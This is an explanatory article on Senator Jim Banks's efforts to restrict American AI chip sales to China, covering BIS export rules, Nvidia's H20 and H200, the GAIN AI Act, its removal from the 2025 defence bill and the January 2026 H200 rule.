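# Senator Jim Banks on AI chip sales to China

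## Banks, American chip controls and his China record to July 2025

Jim Banks is a Republican senator from Indiana and one of the main advocates in Congress of restricting the sale of American AI chips to China. These chips are the processors used in data centres to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market, and AMD is its main American competitor. Since 2022, the US government has limited which of these chips may go to China, but Republicans disagree about how strict the limits should be. Banks wants Congress to write tight limits into law. President Donald Trump's administration, in office since January 2025, has both tightened and loosened the rules. Nvidia has pressed for more sales to China.

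Banks served in the Indiana State Senate from 2010 to 2016, taking a leave of absence to deploy to Afghanistan, and then spent four terms in the US House of Representatives, according to his office's *Senator Jim Banks Bio* (2025). In 2021 and 2022 he chaired the Republican Study Committee, the largest conservative caucus in the House. Trump endorsed him for the Senate in 2023, and he won the seat in November 2024, the Indiana Daily Student (2024) reported. Axios (2024) described him as in lockstep with Trump. The Associated Press, in *Republican Rep. Jim Banks wins Indiana's open U.S. Senate seat* (2024), called him a "combative defender" of Trump and noted that he voted against certifying Joe Biden's victory in the 2020 election. His objections to chip sales are therefore hard to attribute to any general opposition to the president.

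His committee seats give those objections some practical weight. WISH-TV, in *Sen.-elect Jim Banks announces 119th Congress committee assignments*, listed banking and armed services among them. The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, as Bloomberg Law noted in *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026). The Armed Services Committee drafts the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence bill to which members often attach other measures because Congress passes it every year.

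### How the chip controls work

Export controls bar the export of certain goods to certain countries, or allow it only with a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for goods with both civilian and military uses and grants the licences. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Alan Estevez, who led BIS under Biden, told the Senate Banking Committee that the bureau had used the act to impose its controls on Russia.

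BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, defined by technical thresholds, and an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that can receive American technology only under licence. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer applies to BIS, and officials from the Defense, State and Energy departments review the application alongside Commerce. Most trade needs no licence. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Congress Considers Legislation to Shift Export Control Jurisdiction* (2022), called the volume of licences statistically insignificant compared with the millions of exports each year, and noted that Commerce knows little about shipments that don't need one.

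On 7 October 2022 BIS extended its controls on China to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them (WITA, *U.S. Export Controls Against China*, 2024). The rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, because training a large model requires linking thousands of chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and began to judge chips on "total processing performance", which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more now needed a licence for China, and some weaker chips did too, depending on their performance per unit area of silicon.

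Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It scores 2,368, below the 2,400 at which a chip of its size would have needed a licence. Nvidia also gave it fast memory, since the 2023 rule put no limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its own memory. This rate largely determines how quickly a finished model can produce answers. In April 2025 BIS restricted the H20 by informing Nvidia directly that it needed a licence for China. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. The administration reversed its position on the H20 that July.

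The table uses Nvidia's published specifications, with the B200 standing for the Blackwell generation.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 terabytes per second | BIS required a licence from April 2025; the administration agreed in July 2025 to grant licences |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 terabytes per second | Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved buyers |
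| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8.0 terabytes per second | Trump left Blackwell out of the December 2025 decision |

The H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20 but only a fifth more memory bandwidth. The H20 is a poor substitute for training a large model but a much closer one for running it, so a ban on the H20 hurts Chinese companies more than the chip's low processing performance suggests.

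### From an AI race to export licences, 2020 to 2022

Banks took up the issue of chips late. His first major AI work was on the Future of Defense Task Force, a group of four Democrats and four Republicans from the House Armed Services Committee, which he co-chaired with Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat. In *Future of Defense Task Force Report 2020*, Moulton, Banks and colleagues (2020) judged that China would be the greatest danger to American prosperity and security for the next two to three decades. They expected the winner of the AI race to hold a "critical, and perhaps insurmountable" military and economic advantage. They also cited China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and its exports of surveillance technology.

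Their remedy was mostly to build more at home. They took the Manhattan Project, the crash programme that produced the atomic bomb, as the model for winning the race, and they wanted every major weapons programme to consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before it received money. They asked the government to spend at least one per cent of national output on basic research. Banks said in a statement, reported in Medill National Security Zone's *Task force*, that the Pentagon had to innovate to keep its military supremacy. The members also proposed a global AI treaty, like the Geneva Conventions and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that every nation developing AI, necessarily including China, would sign.

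None of their fourteen recommendations concerned chip exports. The closest was a proposal to tighten screening of foreign investment in American AI, quantum computing and robotics companies. Moulton and Banks (2023) published a follow-up on how the government had carried out the recommendations, which had 55 parts in total.

As chair of the Republican Study Committee, Banks turned from investment at home to penalties on China. He announced five China bills in a statement archived by Vote Smart, calling the Chinese Communist Party the greatest threat to American freedom and justice. In July 2021 he introduced a much larger bill in the House, the *Countering Communist China Act* (2021), with 33 co-sponsors. Most of it does not concern computing. The official summary, GovInfo's *Countering Communist China Act* (2021), covers measures ranging from sanctions for disinformation and intellectual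 property theft to tax breaks for drug makers, but does not list semiconductors.

One section, though, anticipated his later chip bills. It concerned Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company already on the Entity List. The Secretary of Commerce could not have removed Huawei from the list, or relaxed the licensing rules that came with it, without certifying to Congress that the company had done nothing contrary to American security, was unlikely to do so in future, and was free of Communist Party ownership, control or influence. The committee of officials that manages the list would have had to approve the certification unanimously. Commerce would also have had to add Honor, a Chinese phone maker, within 180 days, and to send Congress a monthly report on every application to export to either company and its outcome. Banks was trying to take a decision away from the executive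 branch, and to make the rest of its licensing visible to Congress, while a Democrat was president.

He was less interested in subsidising American chip production, at least on the terms that Democrats offered. The main China legislation of 2022 was a Senate bill known as USICA and a House bill called the COMPETES Act, each with about $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing. In the Republican Study Committee's *RSC Chairman Jim Banks Blasts Pelosi's COMPETES Act* (2022), he called the House bill weak, complained that it spent billions on unrelated matters, and wrote that his main concern was Chinese Communist Party activity inside the United States. In *Top Ten Blunders to Track During Conference Negotiations*, from April, Banks (2022) urged Republicans to stay opposed unless negotiators changed the legislation substantially, and put wasteful spending first on his list of faults.

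On 28 October 2022, three weeks after BIS issued its first AI chip rule, Banks and two Republican colleagues introduced the Prioritizing National Security in Export Controls Act, his most direct attack on the licensing system. The bill would have moved export licensing from BIS to the Defense Technology Security Administration, a Pentagon office. According to Morgan Lewis, it would have moved a fifth of Commerce's funding with it and barred Commerce's senior executives from transferring to the new licensing office.

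Banks argued that an agency charged with promoting exports cannot also police them. According to the bill's findings, which WorldECR quoted in *Commerce 'inept' at reconciling security and trade needs* (2022), Commerce had approved almost all requests to export technology to China, and BIS had not restricted any "foundational" technology since Congress told it to in 2018. The approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks, since companies that expect a refusal may never apply. Another finding, that the Entity List held only 70 Chinese names, seems to be a mistake, because the list already had several hundred and 70 is closer to the size of a separate BIS list of military end users. The findings also did not take account of the October rule, by far the bureau's strictest action against China up to then. Still, the two missions do conflict, and Morgan Lewis traced the proposal to several years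 of debate in Congress and among think tanks. Neither this bill nor the one on Huawei became law.

Banks also tried to stop federally funded researchers from working with Chinese organisations that take part in "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Vote Smart (2022) records his House bill to do this, and Marco Rubio, then a senator, sponsored the companion bill. Banks, by then a senator himself, introduced a bill with the same aim on 14 May 2025. *Senator Banks Introduces Bill to Block U.S. Tech from Fueling China's Military* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2025) lists AI and semiconductors among the fields the bill covers. Two days later, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was planning a research centre in Shanghai.

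### The letters to Nvidia, May and July 2025

On 28 May 2025, Banks and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Warren is one of the senators furthest from Banks politically. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, they objected to the Shanghai centre on three grounds.

The senators first raised the risk of theft. Nvidia had said it would keep its core chip designs out of China, but they replied that a design company's property consists of knowledge and digital files, which can leave a building without a physical trace. They also cited press reports that the centre would study what Chinese customers wanted and how to satisfy export controls. They thought this risked breaking "the spirit, if not the written word" of the rules. Finally, they objected that the centre would train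 people who might later work for Chinese rivals. They said, for example, that former Nvidia employees in China had founded Biren Technology, a Chinese chip maker now under US sanctions.

The evidence for these objections is uneven. The senators relied on news reports and job advertisements for their claims about the centre itself. One advertisement sought engineers to help guide the development of "next-generation deep learning hardware and software", but the senators had no document showing what Nvidia meant to do there. Biren came out of offices that Nvidia already had in China, so it illustrates the general danger better than the danger from this particular centre. The objection about the spirit of the rules had the strongest support. Nvidia had already designed chips to fall just below a threshold, and the senators cited the H20, which BIS had restricted the month before, as part of a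 pattern. They called the company's pursuit of Chinese sales "reckless and short-sighted". Banks and the Trump administration still agreed on this point.

Much of the letter consists of questions, with a deadline of 20 June. The senators wanted to know:

- what research the centre would do, on which types of chip, and how their performance would compare with the export thresholds;
- how much Nvidia would spend there, how many engineers it would employ and what share of them would be Chinese nationals;
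- whether it aimed to make chips substantially more capable while staying technically within the limits;
- how it would respond if Chinese officials demanded its technology as the price of market access, and whether they had done so before;
- whether it received or expected Chinese subsidies.

Banks's public account went a little further than the letter. In *Banks, Warren Press NVIDIA on National Security Risks of Shanghai R&D Facility* (2025), his office said that the senators had urged Nvidia to halt activities that could empower the Chinese Communist Party. The letter contains no such request, though its hostility to the project is plain. Banks also said in the release that no American company should help the party "close the AI gap".

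An Nvidia spokesperson said that the company was only leasing new space for existing employees, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip*. If that was all, the centre would have added little to the risks that Nvidia's Chinese offices already posed. But that account is hard to reconcile with an advertisement for engineers to work on next-generation hardware, and the lease doesn't show what work is done in the building, which was the subject of most of the senators' questions.

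Banks and Warren wrote again on 11 July, as Huang prepared to travel to China. They asked him to avoid any company that worked with the Chinese military or intelligence services or appeared on the Entity List. The Star, in *US senators warn Nvidia CEO about upcoming China trip* (2025), reported that they also wanted him to avoid companies suspected of undermining the controls, which include firms that BIS has never listed. They worried that his visit could lend such companies legitimacy or involve talk of "exploitable gaps" in American rules.

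The spokesperson's reply, as Export Compliance Daily quoted it, defended selling to China in general, saying that "America wins when U.S. technology sets the global standard," but did not say whom Huang would or would not meet. The spokesperson said that China has one of the world's largest populations of software developers, and that their models should run best on American technology so that other countries choose it too. Banks and Warren had cited Biren as evidence that Nvidia's presence in China breeds competitors, while Nvidia argued that its presence keeps Chinese developers as customers. Within a week, the Trump administration had told the company it could expect licences to sell the H20 again.

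## The H20 reversal and the GAIN AI Act, July to December 2025

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had "assured NVIDIA that licenses will be granted", as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025). Administration officials gave two reasons for the change. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the sales were part of talks with Beijing over rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers buy largely from China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also tied the sales to "the overall trade negotiation" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). He gave a commercial reason too, telling an energy and AI summit, "We don't want to create demand for Huawei" (The National, 2025).

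The two reasons are hard to reconcile, because selling the H20 is not much of a concession to China if it helps the United States by keeping Chinese customers away from Huawei. A Commerce spokesperson told The National that the Biden administration had allowed unrestricted sales of the chip and that the Trump administration was the first to require a licence. That was true, but it did not explain why a chip that needed restricting in April could be sold in July.

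Some Republicans objected openly. John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July that the H20 was well ahead of anything Chinese chipmakers could then produce (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Reuters (2025) called it an unusual case of a Republican disagreeing with Trump in public. On 28 July Warren and four other senior Democrats sent Lutnick a letter expressing "grave concern" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision*, 2025). In August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell in China in return for a share of the revenue, and Moolenaar criticised that deal too (Semafor, *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips*, 2025).

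Banks seems not to have directly criticised the H20 decision in public. No Republican signed the Democrats' letter, so his absence from it means little. But in September his spokesperson said he trusted Trump's judgement on China, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025). Banks was willing to criticise Nvidia, but instead of criticising the president's decision, he wrote a bill that would have put conditions on it.

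### What the GAIN AI Act would have required

Banks and Warren submitted the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act on 2 September as an amendment to the Senate's NDAA. Its central provision was a right of first refusal, under which a company could not get a licence to sell an advanced AI chip to China or certain other countries without first offering it to American buyers. The Congressional Record prints the text as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

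The bill's definition of an advanced chip closed the gap that Nvidia had used for the H20. The H20 still fell below the bill's thresholds for processing performance, but the bill also covered any chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, about a third of the H20's bandwidth.

An early Tom's Hardware report said the GAIN AI Act would put American buyers ahead of all overseas customers, including those in allied countries. Banks denied this in a statement to National Review, reproduced in his office's *Jim Banks' AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025): "This bill will not restrict chip exports to our allies." He was right about the priority rule, which applied only to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and countries that hosted, or meant to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country.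 But a separate clause required a licence for exports to most of the world, exempting three listed groups of mainly friendly countries. Thailand and the Philippines, both American treaty allies, are in none of the three groups, so exports to them would have needed a licence, though the seller would not have had to offer the chips to Americans first.

Banks and his co-sponsors rewrote the bill in October. In Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025), he said they had made it "stronger in a lot of ways" without changing its intent. On 6 November he introduced it as a separate bill, S. 3150, with Warren, Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick, and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons. The new text, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), differs from the September amendment in most details.

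| | September amendment | S. 3150 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports that need a licence | Those to most of the world, outside listed groups of mainly friendly countries | Those to any company located in a country of concern, or with its headquarters or ultimate parent there |
| Countries where the priority rule applies | Those under a comprehensive US arms embargo, and those hosting or planning to host a related military or intelligence facility | About two dozen countries on existing US embargo and terrorism lists, including China, with Hong Kong and Macau |
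| Notice to American buyers | Must give the price, quantity and other terms of the planned sale | Need not give prices, contract terms, delivery schedules or customers' names |
| Meaning of "backlog" | Undefined | Documented American orders that the seller cannot fill within standard lead times |
| How far ahead the seller must look | No stated limit | 12 months |
| Chips not designed or marketed for data centres | Covered if they meet the thresholds | Exempt |
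| American companies' own data centres abroad | No special treatment | "Trusted" companies need no licence under the existing chip controls, outside countries of concern |

The revision was stronger in its coverage. It applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, such as Malaysia, whereas coverage under the September text had depended only on the country receiving the chips. It also covered products "functionally equivalent" to those on the BIS list, which would have made it harder for Nvidia to design another chip just under a threshold.

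It was looser in other ways. The data-centre exemption excluded gaming cards, some of which have enough memory bandwidth to meet the September definition. It also dropped the near-worldwide licence requirement, which made Banks's assurance about allies accurate. The exemption for "trusted" companies would have relaxed controls already in force. To qualify, a company would have had to keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to ten per cent, secure its chips against diversion to forbidden buyers, and submit to annual audits or attestations. This exemption suited large cloud companies with data centres overseas. Amazon and Microsoft received the changes well, according to Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025).

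### How a sale to China would have worked

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 H20s from Nvidia while an American start-up is still waiting for 200 H200s. Under S. 3150, Nvidia would have to publish a notice offering the H20s to American buyers and wait at least 15 business days. An American company could request some or all of them. It would then have another 15 business days to take "material steps" towards completing the purchase, and Nvidia would have to prefer it to the Chinese customer. The start-up probably doesn't want H20s, which are much weaker than the chips it ordered. If no other American company wants them either, all 10,000 would still be available to the Chinese customer.

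The start-up's own order can still stop the sale. Nvidia must also certify that it has no backlog of American orders for the H20 or for any comparable chip with a substantially similar production process or supply. The H20 and H200 are both versions of Nvidia's Hopper design, so the H200 would very likely count. If Nvidia can deliver the 200 chips within its standard lead time, even if that time is long, it can certify that there is no backlog. If it can't, it can't truthfully complete the application, and BIS must refuse the licence.

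The refusal would cover all 10,000 chips, because nothing in the bill scales it to the size of the late order. The right of first refusal gave the bill its slogan and would have redirected only the chips that Americans chose to buy, but the backlog condition could have blocked a whole shipment because of one small customer's late order. Nvidia would also have to certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or cutting critical production capacity for American buyers, during the following 12 months. It would have to certify, too, that it was not giving the Chinese company a better price or better terms than it gave Americans.

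Once the start-up has its chips and Nvidia can meet the other conditions, Nvidia may apply for a license. BIS would then decide under its ordinary rules and could still refuse, but the bill would not require it to. With American demand met, China could buy H20s, and more powerful chips, in any quantity that BIS would license.

The September amendment had taken a harder line, but only in its opening "sense of Congress", a statement of policy without legal force. It favoured refusing licences for any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or above, even if no American buyers were waiting. The H200 scores more than three times that. S. 3150 dropped the statement and kept the rule that American buyers go first. Banks described this fairly in his office's *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025), where he said the United States should use its technology to strengthen itself "before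 sending it to adversaries overseas". The rule fits poorly with his statement in May that no American company should help the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI, because the bill would have let Nvidia do so when chips were plentiful.

### Whether sales to China left Americans short

The bill therefore depended on chips being scarce. Its September text asserted that demand far exceeded supply, that Americans were waiting many months for the latest chips, and that making chips for China used capacity that would otherwise serve Americans. In April, before BIS restricted the H20, Warren had made a similar claim in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Urges Commerce Department to Block AI Chip Exports to China* (2025).

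TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, has a limited number of production lines, and Nvidia also needs advanced packaging and high-speed memory, both of which take time to expand. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned for the bill, argued in its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) that exports to China compete with American orders for all three. The group added that if chips really were plentiful, Nvidia had little to fear, since it could fill its American orders and then export. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that there had been more willing buyers than chips since 2022, so any chip sold to China would have come at the expense of a customer elsewhere.

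Nvidia rejected this. It posted on X that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other Nvidia products", and said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". The company also said Americans were buying H100s, H200s and Blackwells, while China could get only the weaker H20.

That last point doesn't answer the argument about capacity. Different chips can still use the same factories and components, as Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told Transformer, so Nvidia could in theory make more Blackwells for Americans in place of H20s. In practice, switching is slower because Blackwell uses a different form of packaging. The H200 is a closer substitute. Nvidia's denial was strong for chips it had already made. It had been left holding H20 stock when BIS imposed the April restriction, and selling finished chips takes up no production capacity.

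There was less evidence about whether capacity was actually short. Huang told investors that "everything is sold out" and that AI start-ups were "scrambling to get capacity", but Nvidia then distinguished chip sales from cloud rentals. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst whom Transformer cited, agreed that a start-up may struggle to rent computing power while Nvidia can still supply new chips, and said that a wait of some months is normal for advanced processors. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years.

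The largest buyers complained more about electricity than about chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told investors in October that power was perhaps the bottleneck, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said her company had been short of space or power, not processors. This is better evidence than Nvidia's denials of a shortage, since both companies supported the bill and had no obvious reason to play down a shortage. But Jassy added that the bottleneck might move to chips at some point. Amazon and Microsoft are also among Nvidia's most important customers, so their experience is weak evidence about the start-ups and universities that Banks and Warren said they wanted to help, which have far less bargaining power. Smaller buyers may also have kept quiet. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible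 Innovation said AI companies feared Nvidia would move them to the back of the line if they spoke out, though he offered no example.

Banks and Warren stated the premise too broadly. It holds for newly made chips when production is at its limit, but not for existing stock or when buildings and power are the constraint. Even when production is at its limit, a chip withheld from China might not go to an American buyer, because Nvidia could sell it in Europe or the Gulf. It was also unclear in the summer of 2025 how many H20s China would buy. Soon after the reversal, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which cast doubt on the company's prospects there, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*.

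### The case against the bill

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, wrote the fullest attack on the bill in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, taking the opposite side from Allen at the same think tank. He argued that chip controls exist to keep dangerous technology from China, while this bill would ration less advanced chips for the benefit of American customers. In his view, this was protectionism and revived parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip limits that the Trump administration had scrapped in May. He expected the paperwork to delay deliveries and the lost revenue to slow American research.

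His charge of protectionism is partly fair, since the bill made sales depend on American demand rather than on the danger of a particular sale. But he also described the chips in question as "not otherwise restricted" for Chinese users, although the H20 had needed a licence since April. The comparison with the Diffusion Rule fit the September amendment, which required licences almost worldwide, much better than the November bill.

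Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* objected on free-market grounds and called the bill a "government-imposed price control". The bill would not have set prices, although it would have barred better terms for foreign customers. The libertarian magazine also cited a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study which found that earlier export controls had cut the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion within 20 days. That figure measures how investors reacted to other controls, and it is a poor guide to the effects of the GAIN AI Act, which would have let foreign sales go ahead once American customers had their chips.

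If there was no shortage, as both critics maintained or suggested, most of the harm would have had to come from delay and uncertainty. Brookings examined these in the most detail. A Chinese buyer who knows that an American can take the chips at the last minute will offer less for them or go to a supplier outside the United States. A seller who honestly foresees no backlog may look careless a year later if demand jumps or a factory falls behind, and officials may disagree with the company about what counts as a "standard" lead time. Brookings also objected to the public disclosure of pending deals. S. 3150 already partly addressed this by letting sellers keep prices and customers' names private, but it left the judgement about backlogs largely to BIS.

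### From Senate passage to defeat

The House passed its NDAA without the GAIN AI Act on 10 September, by 231 votes to 196, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). In the Senate, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, included the act in his package of amendments. By late September, Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to remove it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). But the Senate passed its NDAA with the act included on 9 October.

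Negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text. This favoured the bill's opponents, who no longer needed to win a Senate vote and only had to persuade House leaders to reject something the House had never passed. On 19 November Axios reported, from four unnamed sources, that Sacks had led the effort to drop the measure and that the White House Office of Legislative Affairs now backed him. Administration officials were calling lawmakers, including Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, and telling them to oppose it. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) gave a similar account the next day and noted that the bill's "America first" framing had been meant to appeal to the administration.

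In *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, Ryan Fedasiuk (2025) wrote that the lobbying, if accurately reported, was one of the administration's "more baffling policy reversals". Trump's own AI plan, published in July, had called for new export controls and for closing loopholes in existing ones. But Sacks wanted Chinese companies to stay dependent on American chips, and a rule that put conditions on every sale to them worked against that.

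Nvidia fought the bill publicly, and the Semiconductor Industry Association also opposed it. On 3 December, Huang came to Washington, met Trump and members of Congress, and told reporters outside the House Speaker's office that he was there to "answer questions about AI". Negotiators left the measure out that week. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, described this as a massive lobbying win for the company. It is hard to say how much Nvidia contributed, because the White House had been pressing for the same result since well before Huang's visit. Negotiators were open to some other China measures. Sources told Nextgov/FCW (*Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025) that they expected limits on American investment in Chinese technology to survive, although the House had left those out of its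 version as well.

Banks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that autumn that Nvidia's opposition to the bill made him "very suspicious" (*Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*), and he complained that the company was spending "literally millions of dollars" on lobbying against him. Nvidia opposed the bill openly and had an obvious commercial motive, so his suspicion adds little to what the company had already said. The evidence against Sacks is firmer, since several outlets reported his campaign against the bill between September and November. Lutnick's part is much less clear. He defended the H20 sales in July, and his department would have had to run the new licensing system, but press accounts of the lobbying attribute no specific act against the bill to him.

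The Commerce Department later borrowed from the bill for its January 2026 rule on the H200. According to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), Banks welcomed that at a forum in March and said Congress still needed to put it into law.

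## The H200 decision and the dispute over selling to China, December 2025 to March 2026

On 8 December 2025, days after negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. Biden-era rules had kept the chip out of the country. Trump wrote on social media that he had told China's leader, Xi Jinping, who had "responded positively". According to AP, the decision did not cover Blackwell or the newer Rubin generation, and the Commerce Department was working out similar terms for AMD and Intel.

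The government would take 25 per cent of the profit, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, but *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, by the think tank ITIF, called the charge a fee on sales. According to the Lexington Institute's *Global Dominance for U.S. AI Tech Stack is a National Security Goal*, the chips, made in Taiwan, would pass through the United States for a security inspection, and Nvidia would pay an import duty before sending them on to China. This route has a legal advantage because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Importers normally pay duty on the value of the goods rather than on their profit, so ITIF's description seems closer.

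BIS released the rule that put the decision into effect on 13 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a licence for an H200 going to China. It would now give applications "case-by-case consideration rather than a presumption of denial", as a BIS spokesperson put it in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), provided that the seller met extra conditions. BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* gave the main ones:

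- an independent laboratory must test the chips and confirm what they can do;
- China may receive no more than half as many chips as American customers buy;
- Nvidia must certify that there are enough H200s in the United States;
- Chinese customers must show "sufficient security procedures" and may not use the chips for military purposes.

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, praised the requirement that sellers check who their customers are. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, was more skeptical. He said the rule would give the Commerce Department a lot of new work and would rely on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their own customers.

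### Banks's response and McCormick's

Banks made no known public comment in the days after the announcement or the rule, though he may have objected in private. His earliest known remarks on the H200, on 24 March 2026, ten weeks after the rule, were approving. By contrast, two Democratic co-sponsors of the bill he had written on chip sales to China, the Senate's best-known on the subject, condemned the decision at once. Warren and Chris Coons joined other Democrats in calling it a "colossal economic and national security failure".

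Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, a Republican co-sponsor and close ally of Trump, also questioned the decision that week. "I'm not clear on why that is the right path for us," he said at the Aspen Institute, in an answer Griffing quoted at length in *'I'm Concerned'*. McCormick had discussed the policy with Huang several times and understood the argument to be that selling advanced chips would slow China's efforts to make its own. He didn't believe it, because he expected China to do everything it could to build an independent industry anyway and thought American chips were more likely to speed its progress than slow it. He named the GAIN AI Act and the SAFE Chips Act, another bill he had co-sponsored, as ways to "put brakes on that".

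McCormick's dissent was mild, since he also praised Huang and said he wanted to be convinced. But it shows that a Republican on good terms with the president could question the decision openly and cite Banks's own bill in doing so. Others were more guarded. Michael McCaul of Texas told a House hearing in January that "you cannot sell military-grade AI technology to China", but did not mention the H200. Mast had already introduced a House bill in December, called AI OVERWATCH, that would require the administration to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries, as Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported. Banks later used the same name for a Senate bill.

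### Two readings of the January rule

When Banks did comment, he presented the rule as a partial victory. In March he said that Commerce had "incorporated much of GAIN AI" into it. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) went a little further in July, stating that the rule contained the bill's "core principles". Warren, who wrote the bill with him, argues that the rule, if applied in good faith, would permit no H200 sales to China.

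The rule resembles the bill in one important respect, since Nvidia must certify that American supply is sufficient, much as S. 3150 would have made it certify that it had no backlog of American orders. But none of the conditions that BusinessWorld listed requires Nvidia to offer the chips to American buyers before selling them to China, a right of first refusal that was the bill's best-known provision. The cap of one half was not in the bill. "Much of GAIN AI" is therefore a reasonable description of the conditions, but Banks did not mention that the rule also loosened the controls by ending BIS's presumption that it would refuse H200 licences.

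Warren's reading, like the GAIN AI Act, depends on the premise that chips are scarce. Nvidia can easily certify that there are enough H200s unless American customers are still waiting for them, in which case it can't honestly do so and the sale should fail. The ban on military use could also block many sales if BIS enforced it strictly, since the Pentagon links the largest Chinese technology companies to the Chinese military.

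BIS did not apply the rule Warren's way. By 11 May 2026 it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications, according to ABC News's account of a House Foreign Affairs Committee report. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The two sellers had asked to export more than 3.4 million chips. Under the cap, shipping all the approved chips would require American sales of about 1.76 million, and shipping all those requested would require 6.8 million. The approvals show that Commerce officials could read the conditions as compatible with very large exports, though they don't prove that BIS ignored the supply condition, since American buyers had largely moved on to newer chips. Banks has asked Congress to write the rule into law,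 but putting the same words in a statute would leave those officials with the same discretion.

### Sacks's case for selling

Sacks had argued since July 2025 that the United States should keep its best chips from China but sell it older ones. He called the H20 "deprecated" and wanted American companies to take market share from Huawei (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). In December he defended H200 sales on the same grounds. He said the calculation was that by "selling not the best but lagging chips to China" the United States could "take market share away from Huawei" (quoted in Transport Topics, *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*).

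ITIF made the fullest case for allowing the sales. It argued that Huawei needs revenue from customers to develop better chips, and that a ban on Nvidia gives Huawei the whole Chinese market. Most AI developers write programs that run on Nvidia's platform, CUDA, which has many ready-made tools, while Huawei has its own platform, CANN. Switching between the two is slow and expensive, so a Chinese company that has rebuilt its work around Huawei's chips may not return even if Nvidia's are better. Sales to China also fund Nvidia's research, which helps it stay ahead. For that reason ITIF supported the decision but opposed the 25 per cent fee.

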